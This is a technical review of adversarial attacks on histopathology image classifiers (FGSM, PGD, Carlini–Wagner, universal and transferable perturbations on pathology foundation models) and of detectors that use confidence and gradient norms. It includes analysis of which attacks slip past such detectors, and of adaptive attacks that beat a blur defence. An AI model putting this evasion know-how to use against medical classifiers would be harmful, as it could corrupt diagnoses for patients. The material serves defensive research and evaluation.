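# Detecting adversarial images in histopathology classifiers from gradients and confidence

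## Classifiers, adversarial images and detectors

Histopathology is the study of diseased tissue under the microscope. Pathologists cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and mount them on glass slides, which many laboratories now scan and store as digital images. A neural network trained on such images, called a classifier, can sort new ones into diagnostic classes, such as the subtypes of a cancer. As with image classifiers in general, an attacker can make it give the wrong class by making very slight, specially computed changes to the pixels that leave the image looking the same to a person. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

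One response to adversarial images is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate procedure that flags suspicious images. A detector can use two numbers that the classifier already provides: its confidence in its answer, and how steeply its error measure changes when the pixels change. *DAPHne* (Babuc, 2026) combines the two into a single score for pathology images.

### From slide to label

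The full scan of a glass slide, called a whole-slide image, is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches or tiles. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, followed a typical procedure for kidney and stomach cancers. Their patches measured 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each covered a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. They adjusted the colours to a common standard, discarded background and blurred patches, and used 100 random patches from each slide. For training, they labelled every patch with its slide's diagnosis, without anyone outlining the tumours by hand. To classify a slide, they averaged the predictions for its patches.

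When a slide's probability is the average over 100 patches, changing one patch can shift it by at most 0.01, so an attacker who wants a different diagnosis usually has to alter many. A detector that works patch by patch produces 100 separate results, which someone then has to combine. Other image collections involve no averaging. Babuc tested DAPHne partly on Pap smear images of single cells, where each altered image produces one wrong answer.

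To the network, a patch is a long list of numbers: three colour values per pixel, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A patch of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

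The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence, c(x), is that probability. If the logits for three kidney cancer subtypes are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. The formula does not ensure that a classifier is right 93.6% of the time when its confidence is 0.936.

Training also needs a measure of error, the loss L(x, y) for an image x and a label y. This is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p_y. In the example, it is 0.07 if the first subtype is correct and 4.07 if the third is. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same algorithm can compute the derivative with respect to every pixel value. The vector of these derivatives, ∇ₓL, is the gradient that attackers follow, and its length is the gradient norm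 that a detector can monitor.

### What makes an image adversarial

An adversarial example has the form x′ = x + δ, where x is an ordinary image and δ is a change chosen to make the classifier go wrong, with a size no greater than a perturbation budget ε. Much of the work on images measures size as the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞) and gives the budget as a fraction of 255, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets every value move up or down by up to four steps. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also built attacks for the Euclidean length of δ (L2) and the number of altered pixels (L0), and cautioned that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

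*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why changes this small can matter. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed budget ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. With the 786,432 values of the patch above, an average weight magnitude of 0.001 and a budget of 2/255, the sum shifts by about 6, which is twice the lead of the winning logit in the example. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, since its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

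Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes across many inputs to add up to a large shift in the output. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) recounts Tanay and Griffin's objection that the original weighted sum also grows with the number of inputs, so the shift need not be large in proportion. Tanay and Griffin instead attributed the problem to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's top two classes tie. If the boundary runs close to the real images at a slight tilt, a small change in the right direction can move an image across it.

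### How attackers find the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative. Every colour value therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

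Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and makes a correction after each:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

In projected gradient descent (PGD), the projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. The basic iterative method (BIM) is similar but always starts from the unaltered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points around each image, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The loss rose, levelled off after a few steps and ended at a similar value from nearly every start. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

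"PGD" covers attacks of unequal strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. It found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and it also found five programming errors. A detection rate "against PGD" is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps.

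FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible while keeping δ within a set size. A minimal-change attack searches for the smallest δ that changes the label. Carlini and Wagner's version minimises the sum of the size of δ and a penalty that stays positive until the wrong class has the largest logit. The penalty is weighted by a constant, and the attack searches for the smallest constant that still produces a wrong label. The changes it finds can be so small that rounding the pixels to whole numbers weakens the attack. When necessary, Carlini and Wagner ran a further search over whole-number values to restore it. DeepFool, another minimal-change attack, treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes.

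In a generator-based attack, the attacker does most of the computation in advance by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Babuc's generator turned 100 random numbers into a perturbation, and he trained it to preserve the overall appearance of the tissue while causing classification errors. He set no explicit limit ε on the perturbation, so the resulting images only loosely fit the definition of an adversarial example.

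A universal perturbation takes even less computation to apply. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one small pattern, added to many natural images, makes a network misclassify most of them, and that the same pattern also works well on other networks. A common limit on the size of the perturbation is 10/255, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021). An attacker who had such a pattern for tissue could add it to every patch of a slide without computing a new one each time.

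### Just past the boundary, or well beyond it

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack effectively does the same. Both leave the image just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. If the perturbation budget is large enough, the classifier ends up assigning as much confidence to the wrong class as it normally assigns to the correct one. Cinà and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which more confident errors require larger perturbations.

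The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter, κ, that controls whether the classifier mislabels the adversarial image with low or high confidence. It sets how far the wrong class's logit must lead before a larger lead no longer lowers the attack's penalty. With two classes, a lead of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−m), so a lead of 0.1 gives 0.52 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. A detector that flags images with confidence below 0.9 would catch the image with the smaller lead but miss the one with the larger lead.

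Even a single step can produce a confident error. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their budget of 0.25 (about 64/255) was very large, though the nearly black-and-white digits remained legible. At budgets of a few 255ths, an FGSM image's position relative to the decision boundary depends on the classifier and on how close the original was to that boundary.

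Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The habit of minimizing perturbations comes from early research into the instability of networks, where the smallest harmful change was the natural measure. An attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis has little reason to stop at the decision boundary when the perturbation budget allows a larger change, and Biggio and Roli recommend maximum-confidence attacks for security testing. Their advice matters for detectors that use confidence, because a low-confidence alarm works best on the images that minimal-change attacks produce.

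### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals can still send it images and study its outputs. The attacker can also train a substitute network on similar data, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images on the real target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such attacks black-box and reports that recent query methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli add that the attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a tissue classifier knows its purpose, roughly what data it was trained on, and that its inputs are pixels.

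An attacker who has the classifier's architecture and weights can compute the gradient and use FGSM and PGD exactly as written above. Babuc's gradient-based tests assume an attacker who has about this much knowledge and does not take the detector into account.

An attacker who knows about both the classifier and the detector can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes. Metzen and colleagues call this a dynamic attacker, as opposed to a static attacker, who has only the classifier. They built a dynamic attack by combining the detector's loss with the classifier's and following the gradients of both. More generally, an attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

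The term "white-box" is used for both of these last two attackers. NIST defines it as full knowledge of the system and includes adaptive attacks. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues use it for full access to the model's parameters, in experiments that include no detector. A reader who sees a "white-box" detection rate therefore has to check whether the attacker had full knowledge of the system or only access to the model's parameters.

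Metzen and colleagues considered access to the detector a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, since users often see a classifier's predictions while a detector's output can stay internal. This is reasonable for a separately trained detector with its own weights, but much weaker for one built on gradients and confidence. Anyone who has a copy of the classifier can compute both signals, and lacks only the rule that combines them and the alarm threshold.

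### Hardening the classifier or adding a detector

The main alternative to detection is to make the classifier itself robust, usually by adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a nested problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the training, which chooses weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the images. If the worst loss is close to zero for an image, no permitted change can alter its predicted label. This guarantee covers only the changes the designer chose to permit at the start, and training can fall well short of it. NIST lists further drawbacks, including lower accuracy on clean images and the computation needed to generate new attacks throughout training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded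 that in pathology the method requires precise knowledge of the future attack. Babuc adds that regulation and validation often make it infeasible to retrain a clinical model regularly.

A detector is a function D(x) that equals 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. It does not change the classifier's weights or predictions. Some detectors need attacked images for training. Metzen and colleagues, for example, froze a trained classifier, attached a small network to its internal layers, and trained that network to separate clean images from attacked ones. Other detectors, including DAPHne, set the alarm threshold from clean images only, which is called clean calibration.

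An alarm is a reason to set the classifier's answer aside, but it doesn't supply the correct diagnosis. A pathologist then has to read the slide, so every alarm takes up a pathologist's time. Drawing on recent theoretical work, NIST considers detecting adversarial images as difficult as building a robust defence.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUC

Suppose a test set holds 200 attacked patches and 1,000 clean ones, and a detector with a fixed threshold produces these invented counts:

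| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked patches | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Clean patches | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, here 170/200, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 20/1,000, or 2%. If the detector flags images that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

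The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. If three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all clean slides, two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a false positive rate of 2%.

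Pathology papers also report an AUC for the classifier's own task. For example, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give a baseline AUC of 0.960 for one network. This measures how well the network separates kidney cancer subtypes, not how well a detector can identify attacks on it.

The detection rate depends on which images count as attacked. A weak attack leaves many images correctly classified. Some evaluations may count every image the attack altered, and others only those whose predicted label it changed. The two counts can give different detection rates for the same detector and attack, because altered images that are still classified correctly may be easier or harder to flag than the rest.

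## How vulnerable pathology classifiers are

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of a tissue classifier under attack in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to recognise patches of breast tissue that contain tumour cells. Their data comprised 1,157 patches with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none. In cross-validation, the network classified 89% of patches correctly, with an AUC of 0.96.

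Foote and colleagues used PGD to compute a separate change for each patch. Every attack succeeded, even when no pixel could change by more than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, which they describe as the smallest change that can alter a pixel value. They also computed one universal perturbation from the training patches and added it to 376 new tumour patches that the network had classified correctly. The network then labelled 319 (84.8%) as free of tumour. They made and tested this perturbation on tumour patches only, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would make the network wrongly report tumour.

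A pathologist labelled the original and individually attacked versions of 20 tumour patches twice. The pathologist recognised 17 of the originals the first time and 18 the second, and 18 of the attacked versions both times. The attacks that fooled the network therefore did not mislead the pathologist. The task was to label the tissue, not to look for signs of alteration, so it did not test whether a pathologist would notice the tampering.

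The attacker in that study had the network's weights. Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) had assumed much less access in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*. They sent patches to a public IBM model that detects mitoses, or dividing cells, and saw only the score it returned, from 0 for normal tissue to 1 for mitosis. By changing a single pixel, usually to bright yellow, they lowered the scores of 3,407 mitosis patches below 0.5. They report a 91% success rate, but this excludes 1,594 attempts in which the search stalled at the start. The rate across all 5,343 attempts is 64%. The reverse attack, which tried to make normal tissue score as mitosis, succeeded on only 173 of 80,725 patches.

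These one-pixel changes often made the classifier noticeably less confident. Over the 3,749 searches that did not stall, the median score fell to 0.14, or a confidence of 0.86 in "normal". Every original had a confidence of at least 0.9, so flagging every patch with a confidence below 0.9 would have caught more than half of the altered patches and none of the originals. However, this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Korpihalkola and colleagues had excluded all patches on which the classifier was unsure to begin with.

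### Convolutional networks and transformers

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues asked whether a different kind of network would resist attack better. They compared ResNet50, a larger convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small tiles and learns how the tiles relate to one another. For the kidney cancer task they trained both on slides from 897 patients in a public American archive and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. The two were equally good on clean images. Under PGD their AUCs for telling the subtypes apart diverged:

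| Perturbation budget | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On stomach cancer, the strongest of these attacks reduced ResNet50's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000. An AUC of zero means the attack completely reversed the ranking of the two subtypes.

If the budgets refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the largest equals only 0.38/255, less than half of one intensity level in an ordinary image file. Saving the image would round this change away, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had loaded it. The experiment measures how sensitive the networks are, but tampering with stored slides would require larger changes.

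Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use transformers, but their own results at a larger budget weaken this advice. On a sample of 450 patches, PGD succeeded against the transformer 14% of the time and against ResNet50 50% of the time at a budget of 0.0015. At 0.1, the rates were 61% and 64%. The researchers gave the larger budget little weight because it was close to what a person can see. However, in a test with three patches, the doctor who served as their observer began to notice the noise only at 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for ResNet50.

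They also found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller than ResNet50's. The normal range of the gradient norm is therefore likely to depend on the network, so a detector that monitors it would need a new threshold when the network changes.

Convolutional networks with ordinary training are very vulnerable to attacks at intermediate budgets. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) tested ResNet-50 on brain tumour images with PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training improved robustness over a comparable method without it by 43.90% for patches, 60.70% for slides and 58.33% for patients. The gap was wider for slides and patients than for patches, so pooling the patches evidently did little to protect the undefended network.

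### One pattern, many models

Many newer pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on as many as millions of slides, but not for any particular diagnosis. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier learns to predict a diagnosis from them. Many classifiers can share one foundation model, so an attack on its features can affect all of them.

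Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, built such an attack. They computed one fixed noise pattern from 900 patches of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine tissue classes, in about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. They made the features of each altered patch as different as possible from those of the original, rather than raising the classifier's loss, and did not use the diagnosis. No pixel value could change by more than 20/255.

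They made the pattern on UNI2-h, a vision transformer, and then added it unchanged to test patches from other patients. It also worked on foundation models whose weights and gradients had played no part in making it:

| Foundation model | Accuracy on clean patches | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

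With nine classes, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so UNI2-h had lost nearly all its diagnostic value. Random noise within the same limit barely affected any of the models. FGSM, which computes a separate change for each image, reduced accuracy only to 67.2% for UNI2-h and 70.5% for Virchow2. Using all 100,000 available patches instead of 900 brought no significant improvement, so an attacker would not need a large collection of slides.

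These results are compatible with Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' finding that transformers are robust. A limit of 20/255 is 0.078, about 52 times the largest limit in their main comparison, and their transformer also failed at 0.1. Transformers seem to resist extremely small changes but fail under larger ones that can still be hard to see. The visibility of these larger changes depends on the tissue. Wang and colleagues describe the altered colorectal patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but acknowledge clear visual changes when they added the same pattern to images of other tumours.

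On those other tumours, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The pattern also lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks on a set of lung and colon images, KimiaNet from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO from 83.14% to 20.01%. Smooth muscle, a uniform tissue with little fine texture, was less affected than other classes. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern's effect across models partly to dark specks in it that resemble cell nuclei. Nuclei matter in most diagnoses, so separately trained models all learn to give them weight, and false nuclei can cause errors in all of them.

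In the earlier *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) used substitute models to attack classifiers of eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node sections. Attacks carried over to the target much better when both models had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They carried over less well when the two models had learned from different data, and a difference in architecture weakened them further. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely entirely on standard components. A hospital that builds on a downloadable foundation model goes against this advice, because an attacker can download the same model.

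Wang and colleagues also tested whether combining many patches would protect a whole slide. They used SlideChat, a system that answers questions about slides, and added a pattern made for its image model, CONCH, to the patches of each slide. Accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all tasks, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. This overall loss of five points, from a low starting level, supports the claim that combining patches does not remove the disruptions, but not Wang and colleagues' stronger claim that they accumulate over a slide.

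### Spread-out errors and confident errors

Wang and colleagues found that the pattern moved probability from the correct class to the wrong ones, with no wrong class consistently gaining the most. If the correct class fell to zero and the eight wrong classes shared the probability equally, the confidence would be 0.125. The real outputs were less even, and their distribution varied between models. Even so, a classifier that normally makes high-confidence predictions would make many low-confidence ones, which a low-confidence alarm could catch. Wang and colleagues did not build such an alarm, so its detection rate is unknown.

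An attack on a single patch tends to have a different effect. Wang and colleagues computed a separate change for each patch by maximising the cross-entropy loss, and the accuracy of UNI2-h on those patches fell from 97.37% to 0.00%. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k, for every wrong class k

The most probable wrong class therefore receives the strongest push. In the earlier kidney example, where the probabilities were 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 and the first subtype was correct, the push on the second subtype's logit is nearly three times the push on the third's. As the attack continues, the second subtype's probability tends to rise further above the third's, and the classifier can end up confident in a wrong answer. The changes are specific to the patch they were made for. When Wang and colleagues added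 the same changes to other patches, accuracy stayed at 95.00%.

An intermediate version of the attack used one pattern for each tissue class. Accuracy on the attacked class fell to 1.42% for the patches used to make the pattern and 29.80% for new patches. The attacker has to know roughly what the tissue is but doesn't need a copy of the patient's image.

The number of classes can also affect how well a confidence alarm detects universal attacks. When the only classes are tumour and no tumour, all the probability that leaves the correct class goes to the other one, so a universal pattern cannot spread it over several wrong classes. Consistent with this, Foote and colleagues report that their universal pattern flipped labels with high confidence. An alarm that performs well on nine tissue types could therefore miss a universal attack on a tumour detector.

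### Defences against the fixed pattern

Because much of the pattern consists of fine detail, Wang and colleagues first tried to blur it away. They passed each patch through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, before it reached the foundation model. This largely restored the lost accuracy, but it also removed much of the image's own detail. They expressed this as a loss of numerical aperture, the property of a microscope lens that determines the finest detail it can resolve. The mildest filter left an effective aperture of about 0.123 and the strongest 0.0246. For green light, the standard formula (wavelength divided by twice the aperture) puts the finest visible spacing at about 2 micrometres with the mildest filter and about 11 micrometres, wider than many cell nuclei, with the strongest.

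The filter also failed when Wang and colleagues computed a new pattern with it in place, so that the pattern had to survive the blurring. This adaptive attack sharply reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h and carried over to the other foundation models.

They next tried robustness tokens, extra learned inputs meant to stabilise a transformer's features, and trained a separate set for each model. The tokens barely affected accuracy on clean patches. Accuracy under attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4% for UNI2-h, and it fell from 24.5% to 19.9% for Virchow and from 48.7% to 9.96% for Prov-GigaPath. Developers need to test a defence on the model they intend to protect, because one that helps one model slightly can seriously harm another.

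The most successful defence was a detector. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish clean patches from altered ones, in two sizes:

| Detection network | Detection rate | Clean patches passed | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.69 million weights | 99.66% | 98.69% | 1.31% |
| 17.42 million weights | 99.78% | 99.52% | 0.48% |

These figures apply to an attacker who ignores the detector. Wang and colleagues report an adaptive attack on the filter but none on the detection network, so the network's high detection rate may depend on the attacker not optimising against it, as the filter's initial success did. The network also learned from examples of the attack, and a fixed pattern that recurs in every altered patch is comparatively easy to learn. A detector calibrated only on clean images lacks this advantage, so its detection rate is not directly comparable.

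For the steps after an alarm, Wang and colleagues propose that the laboratory scan the original glass slide again. If the new scan raises no alarm, someone probably altered the digital file. If it does, the laboratory scans a reference slide that it knows to be clean:

| New scan of the patient's slide | Scan of the reference slide | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Not needed | Digital storage or transfer |
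| Alarm | Alarm | The scanner |
| Alarm | No alarm | The patient's glass slide |

A pathologist examines the tissue independently throughout and can reject the classifier's answer. Wang and colleagues propose this procedure but report no laboratory trial of it. Unusual tissue is likely to cause false alarms. It would probably trigger the detector again on the second scan, while the reference slide would pass, so the laboratory would wrongly suspect that the patient's slide is contaminated.

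### Where tampering could occur

Wang and colleagues list several places where an attacker could add a pattern to a tissue image before it reaches the classifier: the scanner, the transfer to the hospital's image archive, cloud storage and the software that prepares patches. Requests for a second opinion add another, since patients or outside doctors may upload slides from their own devices through a web portal.

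Wang and colleagues also describe a physical attack, in which someone embeds the pattern in glass slides or coverslips during manufacture, so that the scanner would record it with the tissue. They do not report making such a slide. Their pattern follows the grid of tiles into which the transformer divides a patch, so once fixed in the glass it might lose much of its effect if the software cut the patches at a different offset.

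Where an alteration enters the imaging process determines which other protections can help. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, include digital signatures among the building blocks of a secure image archive. If the scanner signs each file, the classifier's software can verify the signature and reject a file if even one pixel value has changed. Unlike a statistical detector, this check does not depend on the size or form of the perturbation. It does not protect against a compromised scanner or a contaminated slide, because the alteration happens before the file is signed.

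Attackers could be insiders as well as outsiders. Bortsova and colleagues point to parties inside healthcare with financial motives, such as providers who could justify unnecessary treatment or companies that want a drug trial to look successful. These parties may already have legitimate access to the images. Bortsova and colleagues also cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images that outsiders could access on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. This read access is enough to collect material for an attack, but changing a patient's file before the classifier processes it requires further access.

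### Recorded incidents

Cyberattacks have repeatedly disrupted pathology services, but the known cases involve blocked systems and stolen data. When the anatomic pathology laboratory at the University of Vermont Medical Center faced an attack in 2020, its downtime policy amounted to a single instruction to stop work (Paxton, 2021). In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), severely disrupted pathology services and cost the NHS about £30 million, according to the University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress*. The attackers also took more than 2,000 patient records from one hospital trust, according to Healthcare Management's *Trust reveals thousands of records were stolen during cyber attack*.

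Silent alteration of images is still a prediction. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* covers a session at a 2026 radiology congress where Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno imagined an attacker who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data, then sells the hospital a list of the files it can still trust. Such an attacker would not need adversarial examples, because generated scans would also work.

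This literature records no adversarial attack on a working pathology system, and every result from Foote and colleagues to Wang and colleagues comes from an experiment. Dell's *Guarding against adversarial machine learning* also mentions no documented case in medical imaging, though it is weak evidence because it is an undated company article. This absence is only mildly reassuring, because a hospital that does not check its images would be unlikely to notice an alteration that looks like normal tissue. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* reports an attack involving chest X-rays at an NHS trust in 2026. However, the article is anonymous, names neither the trust nor the software supplier, and has no independent confirmation, so it does not count as a documented attack.

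## Measuring confidence and gradient size, and what each reveals

An altered patch that looks normal to a pathologist may still produce an unusual confidence or gradient norm in the classifier. Computing the confidence takes one forward pass, and the gradient norm takes an additional backward pass. If the loss is the cross-entropy at the predicted label, the gradient norm contains one minus the confidence as a factor, so it shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 1. This relation largely determines which attacks each measure can detect.

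### Computing the two numbers

For a patch x, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the patch through the network to get the predicted label ŷ and the confidence c(x).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss as if ŷ were the correct label, which gives L = −ln c(x).
3. Backpropagate this loss to the pixels and take the length of the resulting vector, g(x) = ‖∇ₓL(x, ŷ)‖.

Step 2 uses the predicted label because the true label is unknown when the classifier is in use. FGSM and PGD instead follow the gradient computed with the true label. Since L = −ln c, the detector's gradient norm equals ‖∇ₓc‖/c, which is the rate at which the confidence changes with the pixels, divided by the confidence.

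Two implementation details can change g even when the image stays the same. Many programs standardise pixel values before the first layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the gradient with respect to the original pixel values is five times the gradient with respect to the standardised ones. Programs also often average the loss over a batch of patches, which divides each patch's gradient by the batch size. An alarm threshold is therefore valid only if g is computed the same way as when the threshold was set.

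### Why the gradient norm falls as confidence rises

The chain rule splits the pixel gradient into two parts:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e)

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, and e is the one-hot label, with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others. J is the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel value. For three cancer subtypes and a 512 by 512 RGB patch, J has 3 rows and 786,432 columns. The vector p − e contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, which are c − 1 for the predicted class and p_k for each other class k.

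The length of p − e depends almost entirely on the confidence:

‖p − e‖² = (1 − c)² + Σ_{k≠ŷ} p_k² ≤ 2(1 − c)²

The inequality holds because the losing probabilities add up to 1 − c, and the squares of non-negative numbers cannot add up to more than the square of their sum. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor equal to its norm, so

g(x) ≤ √2 · (1 − c(x)) · ‖J(x)‖

In the kidney example, with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, p − e has a length of 0.081, slightly below the limit of 0.090. The formula gives an upper bound on the gradient norm but no useful lower bound. A confident prediction must therefore have a small gradient unless the Jacobian is very large, while an unconfident prediction's gradient may be large or small.

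With two classes the relation is exact:

g(x) = (1 − c(x)) · s(x), where s(x) = ‖∇ₓ(z_ŷ − z_other)‖

The slope s(x) is how fast the winning logit's lead changes as the image moves in the steepest direction. With more than two classes, the winning logit has a separate lead over each losing class. The formula still holds if s(x) is the length of the average of these leads' gradients, weighted by the losing classes' probabilities.

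### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier distinguishes tumour from no tumour and has a slope s of 20 at each of three images. The confidence c gives the logit lead, m = ln(c/(1 − c)). If the lead changes at a constant rate, m/s estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary.

| Image | Confidence | Logit lead | Gradient norm | Estimated distance to the boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
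| Clean | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.60 | 0.41 | 8 | 0.02 |
| Attacked, well past the boundary | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.002 | 0.46 |

The attack that stopped just past the boundary multiplied the gradient norm by 20. Either an alarm for gradient norms above 2 or one for confidence below 0.9 would catch it. The attack that went further produced a gradient norm 200 times smaller than the clean image's, and both alarms would miss it. Its slope would have to reach 4,000 for its gradient norm to equal the clean image's.

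Attackers can choose between these two outcomes. DeepFool and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack usually produce an image like the one at 0.60 confidence, while PGD with a large budget can produce one like the image at 0.9999. Alarms for large gradients and alarms for low confidence therefore tend to miss the same confident errors.

### What the slope adds to confidence

The gradient norm is the slope multiplied by 1 − c, where c is the confidence, so it reflects both. Two patches with the same confidence of 0.98 but slopes of 20 and 200 have gradient norms of 0.4 and 4, and the steeper patch is about ten times closer to the boundary. If attacked patches tend to lie in steeper regions than clean patches of the same confidence, the gradient norm helps to detect them. Otherwise, it mostly duplicates the information in the confidence.

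A detector could also use the slope directly. Dividing g by 1 − c recovers it, but the result is unreliable when the confidence is so close to 1 that rounding errors dominate 1 − c. With two classes, it is safer to backpropagate the logit lead, because it doesn't pass through softmax.

Confidence and gradient norm depend on the scale of the logits as well as on the image. Doubling every logit of the two-class classifier doesn't change its predicted labels or decision boundary. The slope rises from 20 to 40, but the clean image's confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.9996, and its gradient norm falls from 0.4 to about 0.017. The ratio m/s stays the same because m and s both double. Longer training can have a similar effect, since a network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore have very different normal ranges for confidence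 and gradient norm.

### Pixels or weights

Much of the published work on gradient-based detection uses gradients with respect to the network's weights. The chain rule has the same form for these gradients, with J replaced by the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. A weight gradient computed at the predicted label therefore also shrinks as the confidence rises.

A pixel gradient measures how much the loss would change if the image changed slightly, which is close to what an attacker exploits, while a weight gradient measures how much the loss would change if the network's weights changed slightly. Computing the weight gradient's norm separately for each layer gives a list of numbers instead of one, and a detector can learn which layers are useful for identifying adversarial images.

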